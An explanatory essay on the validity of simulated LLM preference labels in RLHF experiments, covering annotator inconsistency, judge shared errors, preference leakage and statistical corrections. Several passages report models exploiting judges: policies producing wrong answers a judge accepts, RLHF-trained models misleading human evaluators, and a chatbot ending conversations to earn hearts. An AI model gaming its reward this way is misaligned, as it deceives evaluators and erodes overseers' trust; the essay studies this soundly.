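*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. It rejects the view that validity depends on how well evidence supports an interpretation. A person's preference can't directly cause the score of a response that the person has never read. For a reward model to be valid in this sense, something about the response, such as its accuracy, would have to affect both people's choices and the score. A reward model that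 responded only to length would not measure accuracy, even if the two were strongly correlated, while one that responded to both would measure accuracy with a bias. If people have no preference between two responses, there is no preference for the scores to measure.

### Do annotators have preferences to measure?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often lack the preferences that RLHF assumes. It draws on sixty years of behavioral research to describe three problems. Annotators may have no preference, since people answer questions even when they have no opinion. They may construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so that a different wording produces a different answer. Researchers may also misread a real preference. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another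 takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they are judging different qualities when they disagree.

To check for these problems, the researchers searched two datasets for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs differed by at least that much.

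In 44 of the PRISM cases, someone had given different ratings to the same response to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as absent preferences, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the rating process, such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

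These figures don't show how common missing preferences are. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the ratings differed, and they inferred the cause mostly from the content. The PluriHarms figure is also hard to interpret, since only three of its seven pairs of prompts had the same meaning. On those three, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, whereas most RLHF labels are comparisons. Someone who uses a 100-point scale erratically may still choose the same response every time they compare the same two. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They are mainly concerned about questions about values.

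The most important finding for simulators is that the more consistent half of annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, so the inconsistency was not symmetrical noise. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale may explain part of the difference in ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, flipping a simulator's labels at random would not reproduce this pattern.

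Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better models of noise, such as those that estimate a separate error rate for each annotator, would not adequately handle such patterns, because they would treat an answer with no information about values the same way as an answer that is informative given a particular wording. They also argue against inattention as the explanation, since the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators who answer inconsistently would improve a reward model.

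Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress among annotators is another source of systematic error. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. Suppose annotators prefer response A 60 percent of the time when rested and 45 percent when stressed, and half of the labels come from stressed annotators. More labels will then bring the estimate closer to 52.5 percent, and a reward model will learn that A is barely better than the other response.

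### Is it enough to reproduce people's choices?

A researcher can reply that none of this matters for simulated experiments, which aim to predict what would happen if annotators supplied the labels. The simulator only has to reproduce the choices annotators would record, whether or not those choices express preferences. Cronbach and Meehl call this kind of goal concurrent validity. Their example is replacing dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test, where the question is whether the two give the same results.

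But they accept any test as a stand-in for another only if the two correlate so highly that neither has more than "negligible reliable variance" of its own. In the earlier example, the underlying correlation was 0.66, so the judge accounts for 0.66², or 44 percent, of the stable variation in people's ratings. The other 56 percent is too much to ignore, particularly when a method chooses its own pairs or optimizes a model against the scores.

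If a simulator meets the condition, the reply protects conclusions about annotators' recorded choices, such as which method would achieve a higher win rate with the same kind of annotators and how many of their labels it would need. It doesn't protect the conclusion that the resulting model is more helpful, honest or safe. If annotators reward confident mistakes, a method might need only a tenth as many labels to reach a given win rate and still produce a less truthful model. Even conclusions about recorded choices lose this protection when the developer changes the instructions or adds a "no preference" option, because annotators may then choose differently.

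A researcher who gives this reply must also reproduce the flaws in people's labels. A faithful simulator would rate the greeting erratically, and its verdict on the reactor prompt would vary with the prompt's wording. A simulator without those flaws might be a better guide to what people value, but it would probably underestimate how many human labels a method needs.

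## What if the trained model exploits the simulator's errors?

A simulator that reproduces people's choices on ordinary responses, including their flaws, can still fail during training, because training shifts the model toward responses that the simulator scores too highly.

Suppose that one ordinary response in 100 contains an invented quotation. The simulator always ranks such a response above one without an invented quotation, people always do the opposite, and their rankings otherwise match. On randomly drawn pairs, the simulator then matches people 98 percent of the time, because only about 2 percent of pairs contain exactly one response with an invented quotation. But best-of-100 sampling picks such a response whenever the hundred include one, which is 63 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can train the model to invent a quotation in nearly every response.

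*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports such a shift on grade-school mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer. An LLM judge gave the rewards, and it saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key. In one pairing, a 3-billion-parameter judge rewarded a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The judge accepted 27 percent of the model's wrong answers at the start and 86 percent after 100 training steps, although the judge itself had not changed. On problems held back for testing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. In one wrong solution that fooled a larger judge, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

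### One simulator as teacher and examiner

Wang could detect the problem because the correct answers were available. Asghari and colleagues had no such check in their label-savings study. Their simulator both labelled the training pairs and calculated the win rates, so any simulator error the model learned would have counted as improvement.

An invented example shows how exploiting the simulator's errors can distort measured label savings. Each model's measured score is its true quality plus the simulator's bias in its favor, for example because its answers sound confident. Both quantities are in Bradley–Terry points relative to a reference model. The two methods gain true quality at the same rate, but one, the fast learner, learns to sound confident sooner.

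| Method | Labels | True quality | Simulator bias | Measured win rate | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60% | 57% |
| Slow learner | 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 70% | 62% |
| Fast learner | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 70% | 57% |
| Fast learner | 100,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 82% | 62% |

The simulator scores the fast learner as highly with 10,000 labels as the slow learner with 100,000, so the fast learner appears to need a tenth as many labels. But people would rate the two methods equally at either number of labels, so the fast learner doesn't actually need fewer.

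An efficient method may well learn the simulator's errors sooner, because labels that reflect the simulator's bias look the same as labels that reflect quality. Information-directed exploration selects the pairs on which its heads disagree, and the heads will disagree about the simulator's errors until they have been trained on enough labels.

The distortion can also make the saving look smaller than it is. Suppose that with 10,000 labels the fast learner reached a true quality of 0.50 and a bias of only 0.10, for a measured score of 0.60. If the slow learner's score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of labels, it needs about 28,000 labels to reach 0.60. The measured saving would then be 2.8-fold, when the real one was tenfold.

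Asghari and colleagues give one example in which the improvement is clearly real. The correct answer to a problem about walking speeds is 50 km. The model trained with offline RLHF calculated 33.33 km and rejected all the answer choices, while the model trained with information-directed exploration got 50 km. But the researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how much of the higher win rate came from better answers.

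### What a second examiner can reveal

A researcher can use a different model, an examiner, to score the results. In the example, an examiner with no bias toward confidence would give both methods a win rate of 57 percent at 10,000 labels, showing that the fast learner does not really need fewer labels. An examiner with half the simulator's bias would give the fast learner 64 percent at 10,000 labels, and the slow learner 59 percent at 10,000 and 66 percent at 100,000. Those results would still suggest that the fast learner needs only about a fifth as many labels.

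Using a different judge has both reduced and increased the measured gain. In *Autorubric* (2026), the Gemini model that supplied the training reward measured a gain of 0.039, while GPT-5.4-mini measured 0.023, too little to distinguish from zero with 81 prompts. The researchers generated new responses for the second test, so some of the difference may be chance. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved an agent's prompt instead of training a model. On the same 12 tasks, a judge from another company measured a larger gain (0.129) than judges related to the ones that had guided the improvement (0.069).

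Rankings seem more reliable. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) compared two training methods and their starting model using two judges that had supplied no training signal. The judges' rankings on quality, calibration and win rate matched the original order in 23 of 24 cases. In the other case, the top two were only 0.005 apart. Singhal and colleagues also used a separate judge, which makes their savings more credible than savings measured only with the simulator that supplied the labels.

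Tests with known answers can also serve as an examiner. Oh and colleagues used them to find that a model with a 98 percent win rate had lost ability. Such tests don't cover qualities like tone, where a simulator's bias may matter most. When two LLM examiners disagree, the researcher still has to find out which is wrong.

### Shared mistakes

A second examiner helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the simulator's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often models make the same mistakes. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent for random choices, and 42 percent of the time on the other, compared with 13 percent.

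Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

An LLM judge's scores become distorted when it shares errors with the model it grades. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, including 58 that the judge also gets right. Both are then wrong on 18 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60 percent of those, the judge marks about 11 wrong answers as right and two right answers as wrong, and it puts the model's accuracy at 69 percent instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models in this way, especially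 those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than themselves.

Using more models as examiners doesn't remove an error that they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The best single model answered 90.5 percent of questions correctly. A majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3 percent right, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

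*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. The researchers measured resemblance separately, from multiple-choice versions of the questions. Their measure works like Cohen's kappa but also adjusts for accuracy, so two models score 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies.

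Judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between resemblance and score. Controlling for the models' accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a large Llama model (71 percent correct versus 67), although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent versus 41).

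These studies used questions with right answers, so they don't directly measure shared errors in preferences. But the same mechanism could affect simulated RLHF, where the simulator, the reward model and the language model may all have had similar pretraining. In the DeepMind study, all three came from Google's model families.

A reward model learns a preference quickly when it depends on something the model already represents. If the simulator overrates a polished, textbook-like style, a reward model with similar pretraining may need few labels to copy the mistake. A person might reject a polished answer because it gives bad advice about a job she has done for years. The reward model may not represent her reason, in which case it would need many more labels to predict her choices. Simulated experiments may therefore understate how many labels every method needs, and by more for some methods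 than for others, which would distort estimates of label savings.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model because of the source of that model's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the smaller ones against one another.

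Their leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gave its student 60 percent and Gemini gave the same student 40 percent, GPT-4o's figure would be 20 percent above the average of 50. The score averages this excess over the two judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6 percent with one student model and 27.9 percent with another. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so leakage is common but not universal.

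Less closely related judges showed less leakage. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the answers, the score fell to 8.9 percent with other models from the same series as judges, and to 2.8 percent with judges from older series. A researcher who wants an independent examiner should therefore avoid close relatives of the simulator, and a new version of the same model may not be different enough.

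Leakage also depended on the training method. It was 23.6 percent when students imitated the teacher's answers, but 5.2 percent when the teacher only chose between two responses and the students learned through DPO. The DPO setup is much closer to a simulated RLHF experiment, so 5.2 percent is the better guide. Still, online training with tens of thousands of labels might pass on more of a simulator's preferences than this short DPO run did.

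The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses, which suggests that the bias doesn't come from recognition. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time, so the teachers had left some trace in the responses. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

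### More convincing without being more correct

People make errors too, and a model trained on their feedback can learn to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with checkable answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

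The researchers trained both models with PPO. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
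|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result for programs. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, and their tangled structure made them hard to check by reading.

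Later work has weakened the evidence from the question-answering task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the passage at all. Training could therefore reward answers for being persuasive but not for being correct.

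Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation. For the programming model, the code had cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, and they did not retrain it.

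In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many developers truncate long inputs. The human results show that people accepted more wrong answers after this training, but this is much stronger evidence about RLHF in which labellers can't check the answers than about RLHF in which labellers can.

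A simulator without people's weaknesses would hide this effect. When Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, the models became more correct, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. A developer who ran only that experiment would have no warning of what might happen with human labels.

Their reward for programs came closer to a realistic simulator. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

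### Are larger simulators harder to exploit?

A defender of simulated experiments can reply that a small model will struggle to exploit a much larger simulator, such as DeepMind's, which should make fewer mistakes. In image generation, *RewardDance* (2025) found that larger reward models resisted exploitation better. Wang's results with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which started with an accuracy of 33 percent, give partial support:

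| Judge | Judge's size relative to the model | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 times | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6 times | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 times | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 times | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15 times | 27% | 89% | 21% |

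Among the Qwen judges, larger ones accepted fewer wrong answers, and the largest kept the model's accuracy from falling. But three judges of about the same relative size ended up accepting 47 to 89 percent of wrong answers. A judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted the damage better than the gap in ability between judge and model did, although 12 pairings are too few to be sure.

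None of the judges clearly improved the trained model's accuracy. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the judges may not be the reason, since training on correct labels didn't clearly help either. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 percentage points from correct labels but showed no detectable gain with any judge, including one almost five times its size.

Wang's judges rewarded the model directly. In the DeepMind study, the simulator's errors could affect the language model only through labels and a separate reward model. That should filter out many rare mistakes, but if the simulator consistently prefers a certain style, the reward model can easily learn that preference.

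Keeping the trained model small doesn't reliably help. Gao and colleagues found that the language model's size made little difference to overoptimization. Larger models seemed to exploit the judge sooner in an experiment by Raychev and colleagues, which used a judge that reasoned before answering. An 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while smaller models were still near their peak at the end. But Li and colleagues found the most preference leakage in the smallest students, perhaps because small models learn mainly superficial features such as format. A small model may therefore learn little more than a large simulator's style, even if the simulator's judgment is subtle.

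Studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues both found that more capable models also tend to share more of their errors. So although a larger simulator may make fewer mistakes, a second strong model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. A simulator that caught every faulty program would also predict the verdicts of Wen and colleagues' evaluators less well than two simple tests did.

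## How can a few human labels check a simulated result?

Simulated labels alone can't show how far a simulator's preferences differ from people's, however many are collected. One common correction adds a term for length or formatting to the Bradley–Terry model and fits it to the simulator's choices. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that those choices alone can't determine the bias. A long response that scores 1.5 may have a quality of 1.5, or it may have a quality of 1.0 and get another 0.5 from the simulator for its length. Both explanations predict exactly the same choices. In 48 sets of comparisons by LLM judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help distinguish the two explanations.

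Researchers can measure the effect of length by padding some answers, as Zheng and colleagues did, but this works only for qualities they think to vary. Human labels on a random sample of pairs measure the simulator's total bias, whatever its cause.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

The standard method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people would prefer a new model's responses to a reference model's. The simulator judges 10,000 pairs and gives the new model a win rate of 70 percent. People judge another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, and prefer the new model in 62 percent. The simulator also judges those 500 and prefers it in 71 percent. Its estimated bias is 9 points, so the corrected win rate is 61 percent:

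corrected win rate = S(10,000) + H(500) − S(500) = 0.70 + 0.62 − 0.71 = 0.61

S is the win rate based on the simulator's labels, and H is the win rate based on people's labels. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the estimate is right on average, whatever errors the simulator makes.

It isn't always precise, though. Suppose people and the simulator each prefer the new model half the time. A single human label has a variance of 0.25, while the variance of the difference between a human label and a simulated one equals the share of pairs on which they disagree. If they agree on 65 percent of pairs, that variance is 0.35, so the researcher would do better to ignore the simulator and average the 500 human labels. The simulator helps only if agreement exceeds 75 percent.

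*PPI++* (2023) removes this problem by giving the simulator a weight, λ:

corrected win rate = H(500) + λ × (S(10,000) − S(500))

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of labels correlate, and researchers can estimate that weight from the 500 pairs. With a weight of 0.3, the corrected win rate in the example would be 61.7 percent.

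An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the simulator's error rates, much as epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the simulator is right 65 percent of the time whichever response people prefer, the formula divides by 0.65 + 0.65 − 1, or 0.3, which more than triples any error in the measured win rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this estimator in large samples, and that for labels with two options, the version with the best weight is as precise as any such method can be.

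### How much does the simulator add?

Combining n human labels with unlimited simulated labels, given the best weight, yields an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels would give alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human labels on the same pairs. When the humans and the simulator each choose each option half the time, ρ equals Cohen's kappa, which is then twice the agreement rate minus one.

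| Agreement with people | Correlation ρ | Value of each human label | Value of 500 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 550 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 670 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 980 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3 | 2,600 |

If the researcher uses the gold model's best guess for each pair, the gold models that matched people's choices on 74 to 79 percent of pairs would make each human label worth about 1.3 to 1.5 human labels used alone. Drawing simulated labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, as in the DeepMind study, loses much of this benefit. For example, if a gold model correctly gives one response in every pair a 73.6 percent chance of being preferred, random draws lower the value of a human label from 1.29 to 1.05.

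In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena to calculate ρ², the share of human labels that a simulator saves, for each pair of models with at least 100 votes. GPT-4 saved 12 percent on average, and so did ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Skywork, another reward model of that size, saved 8 percent, which rose to 25 percent after further training on votes about other models. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the votes, the actual savings closely matched these predictions.

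A 12 percent saving in human labels implies a correlation of only about 0.35 between the simulated and human preferences, although GPT-4 had agreed with people on 87 percent of Chatbot Arena votes without ties. A judge can often agree with people just by favoring whichever of two models is usually better. But it makes the estimated win rate more precise only if it can predict the prompts on which the weaker model wins.

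Adding more simulated labels eventually does little to reduce the number of human labels a study needs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for this number when simulated labels are limited. If ρ² is 0.7 and the target is the precision of 200 human labels, a study with simulated labels on 400 pairs needs 92 human labels, and one with simulated labels on 2,000 pairs needs 65. The minimum is 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7), however many simulated labels the study adds.

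The correction matters even when a judge agrees well with people, although some researchers skip it for that reason. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". More simulated labels don't help, because they reduce random error but leave the bias. With enough labels, even a small bias looks like a significant difference between models.

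Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. By that standard, none of the off-the-shelf judges that Zhou and colleagues tested would be good enough. The rule is for small studies, where estimating the weight adds error. In a larger study, even a 12 percent saving may be worth having, since simulated labels cost little.

### A limit when the judge is no better than the model

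The gain is more limited when a judge evaluates a model at least as capable as itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model succeeds. Simulated labels, however many there are, can then at most double the effective number of human labels.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts. The most useful such judge would catch all 10 failures and wrongly flag 10 successes, so half of the responses it flagged would be fine. Its ρ² would be 0.44, and each human label would be worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead missed 5 failures and wrongly flagged 5 successes, ρ² would be only 0.20.

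The theorem covers scores with two values, such as right and wrong, and human labels on a random sample. It also assumes that the correction is unbiased and ignores the content of the prompts. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference. The limit loosens when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human label can be worth up to four labels used without the judge.

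In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the gain with right-or-wrong verdicts was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

The theorem is less useful for win rates between similar models, because it requires that the judge agree with people no more often than the model wins. When two models are equally good, the win rate is 50 percent, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The general formula still applies, but a gain above two would require more than 85 percent agreement. For similar models on MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 percent of the time, which would make each human label worth about 1.2 labels used without the judge.

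Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal. Later work instead drops the assumption that people label a random sample. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a method for choosing which items to send to the more expensive rater, which helps most when the cheap rater's errors fall mainly on recognisable kinds of item. The benefit can be modest. In Kim's examples, collecting more human labels in the categories where the judge was least reliable reduced the total by at most 13 percent. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to studies that use earlier answers to decide which models to compare next.

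### Each trained model needs its own check

A correction estimated on one model's responses may be wrong for another's. Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as survival. A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates with survival and still shorten lives. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) likewise treat LLM judges' scores as a surrogate for what people want.

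In one experiment, researchers fitted a correction to one model's responses, then used a small sample of trusted labels to test it on four other versions of the model. The correction worked for three, but the corrected ratings were far too high for the fourth, which was designed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment tests the method, not how well any judge matches people.

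The same failure would affect a study of label savings if one method learned the simulator's errors sooner than the other. A correction estimated on the slower method's responses would leave the faster method's score too high. Researchers therefore need new human labels for each method at each label count.

Even a perfect correction to the evaluation shows only how much people like a model trained on simulated labels, not how good the model would have been if people had supplied the training labels. In AlpacaFarm, for example, a corrected evaluation of the model trained on noisy simulated labels would not have shown that training on human labels produced a much better model.

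### A minimal experiment with people

Testing a claim about label savings requires people to label the training data for both methods and score the results. AlpacaFarm did this for several methods, but with only one label count. A minimal version could train two models online, one with active selection and one with random selection. People would label 10,000 pairs for each model, and the researcher would save copies after 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 labels. A different group of people would then compare each copy's responses with a reference model's. If active selection reached a win rate of 58 percent after 2,500 labels and random selection reached it after 10,000, the saving would be fourfold. The researcher could then run the same experiment with the simulator and check whether it produced the same saving.

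Scoring the copies would take more labels than training them. Suppose the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 3-point difference between two win rates near 50 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive. The number of human judgments for each copy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

Six copies would need 26,400 judgments, in addition to the 20,000 training labels. All 46,400 would cost about $14,000 at 30 cents each, or $46,000 at a dollar each. A simulator with a ρ² of 0.25 could reduce the judgments per copy from 4,400 to about 3,300.

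Whether a 3-point difference is small enough depends on how fast the baseline improves with more labels. If each doubling adds one point, a tenfold reduction in labels would mean a lead of 3.3 points, which this experiment could probably detect. A twofold reduction would mean a lead of one point, which would take about 39,000 judgments per copy to detect. The experiment could test DeepMind's tenfold claim but not most of the smaller ones.

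Comparing the two methods' responses directly requires far fewer judgments. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a method with a 53 percent win rate against the reference beats one with a 50 percent win rate in about 53 percent of direct comparisons. Detecting that difference takes about 2,200 judgments in total instead of 8,800, but each new comparison between copies requires its own judgments.

It is usually better to collect these judgments on new pairs than to have more people judge the same pairs. Four labels on each of 1,100 pairs reduce the noise in people's choices, but the result still depends on only 1,100 pairs. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, labelling more items is better than relabelling the same ones when the budget is large.

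These calculations leave out random variation between training runs. If the scores from repeated runs of each method had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A 3-point advantage could then be due to chance, and collecting more human judgments of those two runs would not settle the question. The researcher would need several runs of each method, each with its own training labels, which could become the largest cost.

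### Cheaper checks

Before paying for that experiment, a researcher can see whether the result survives a change of simulator. Several simulated studies already vary the labeller or the noise. For label savings, the most useful changes are those that might affect one method more than the other:

- **The gold model.** Use one from another company, trained on other people's choices, to label the data and a third to score the results.
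- **The noise.** Compare deterministic labels, random draws, uniform errors and errors concentrated on close pairs.
- **The preferences.** Draw each label from one of two gold models that disagree, to imitate a divided group of people.
- **The delay.** Update the models after every 2,000 labels instead of every 64.

If the savings fall from tenfold to threefold when the simulator makes more errors on close pairs, the claim depends on how often people make such errors. A few hundred human labels can measure that. People could label 200 pairs chosen by active selection and 200 chosen at random. If they matched the simulator on 74 percent of the random pairs and 60 percent of the selected ones, the difference would be three standard errors. That would be a good reason to doubt the simulated figure, though it would not give the true savings. Having the same people label the pairs again later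 would help show whether they were inconsistent or consistently disagreed with the simulator.

Agreement among simulators is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine LLM judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. So even if nine simulators all show a tenfold saving, the result could depend on a preference that they share and people don't.

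### Predictions tested on real users

Companies with many users can check a reward model's predictions against what those users do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users can mark a response with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and about one response in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions.

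They then used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. None of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in reaction rate that Meta measured when it tested the versions on users. With only ten versions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the reward model was a good guide to which versions would earn more hearts.

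The researchers next trained the chatbot on the reward model's scores, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to a baseline or to one of two new versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in reaction rate | 95% confidence interval | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | +1% to +19% | 2.0% |
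| 0.3 | +28% | +19% to +37% | 2.8% |

The reward model correctly predicted that both versions would earn more hearts and that the second would earn the most. This is better evidence than a test on fixed responses, because the models had been optimized against the score. But the published comparison gives only the direction and order of the changes, not how closely their predicted sizes matched the real ones.

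People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the more heavily optimized version learned to end conversations unnecessarily. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. It had the highest reaction rate of the three versions, but its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for the other optimized version. The live test therefore validated the reward model as a predictor of hearts, but not as a measure of how helpful people found the chatbot.
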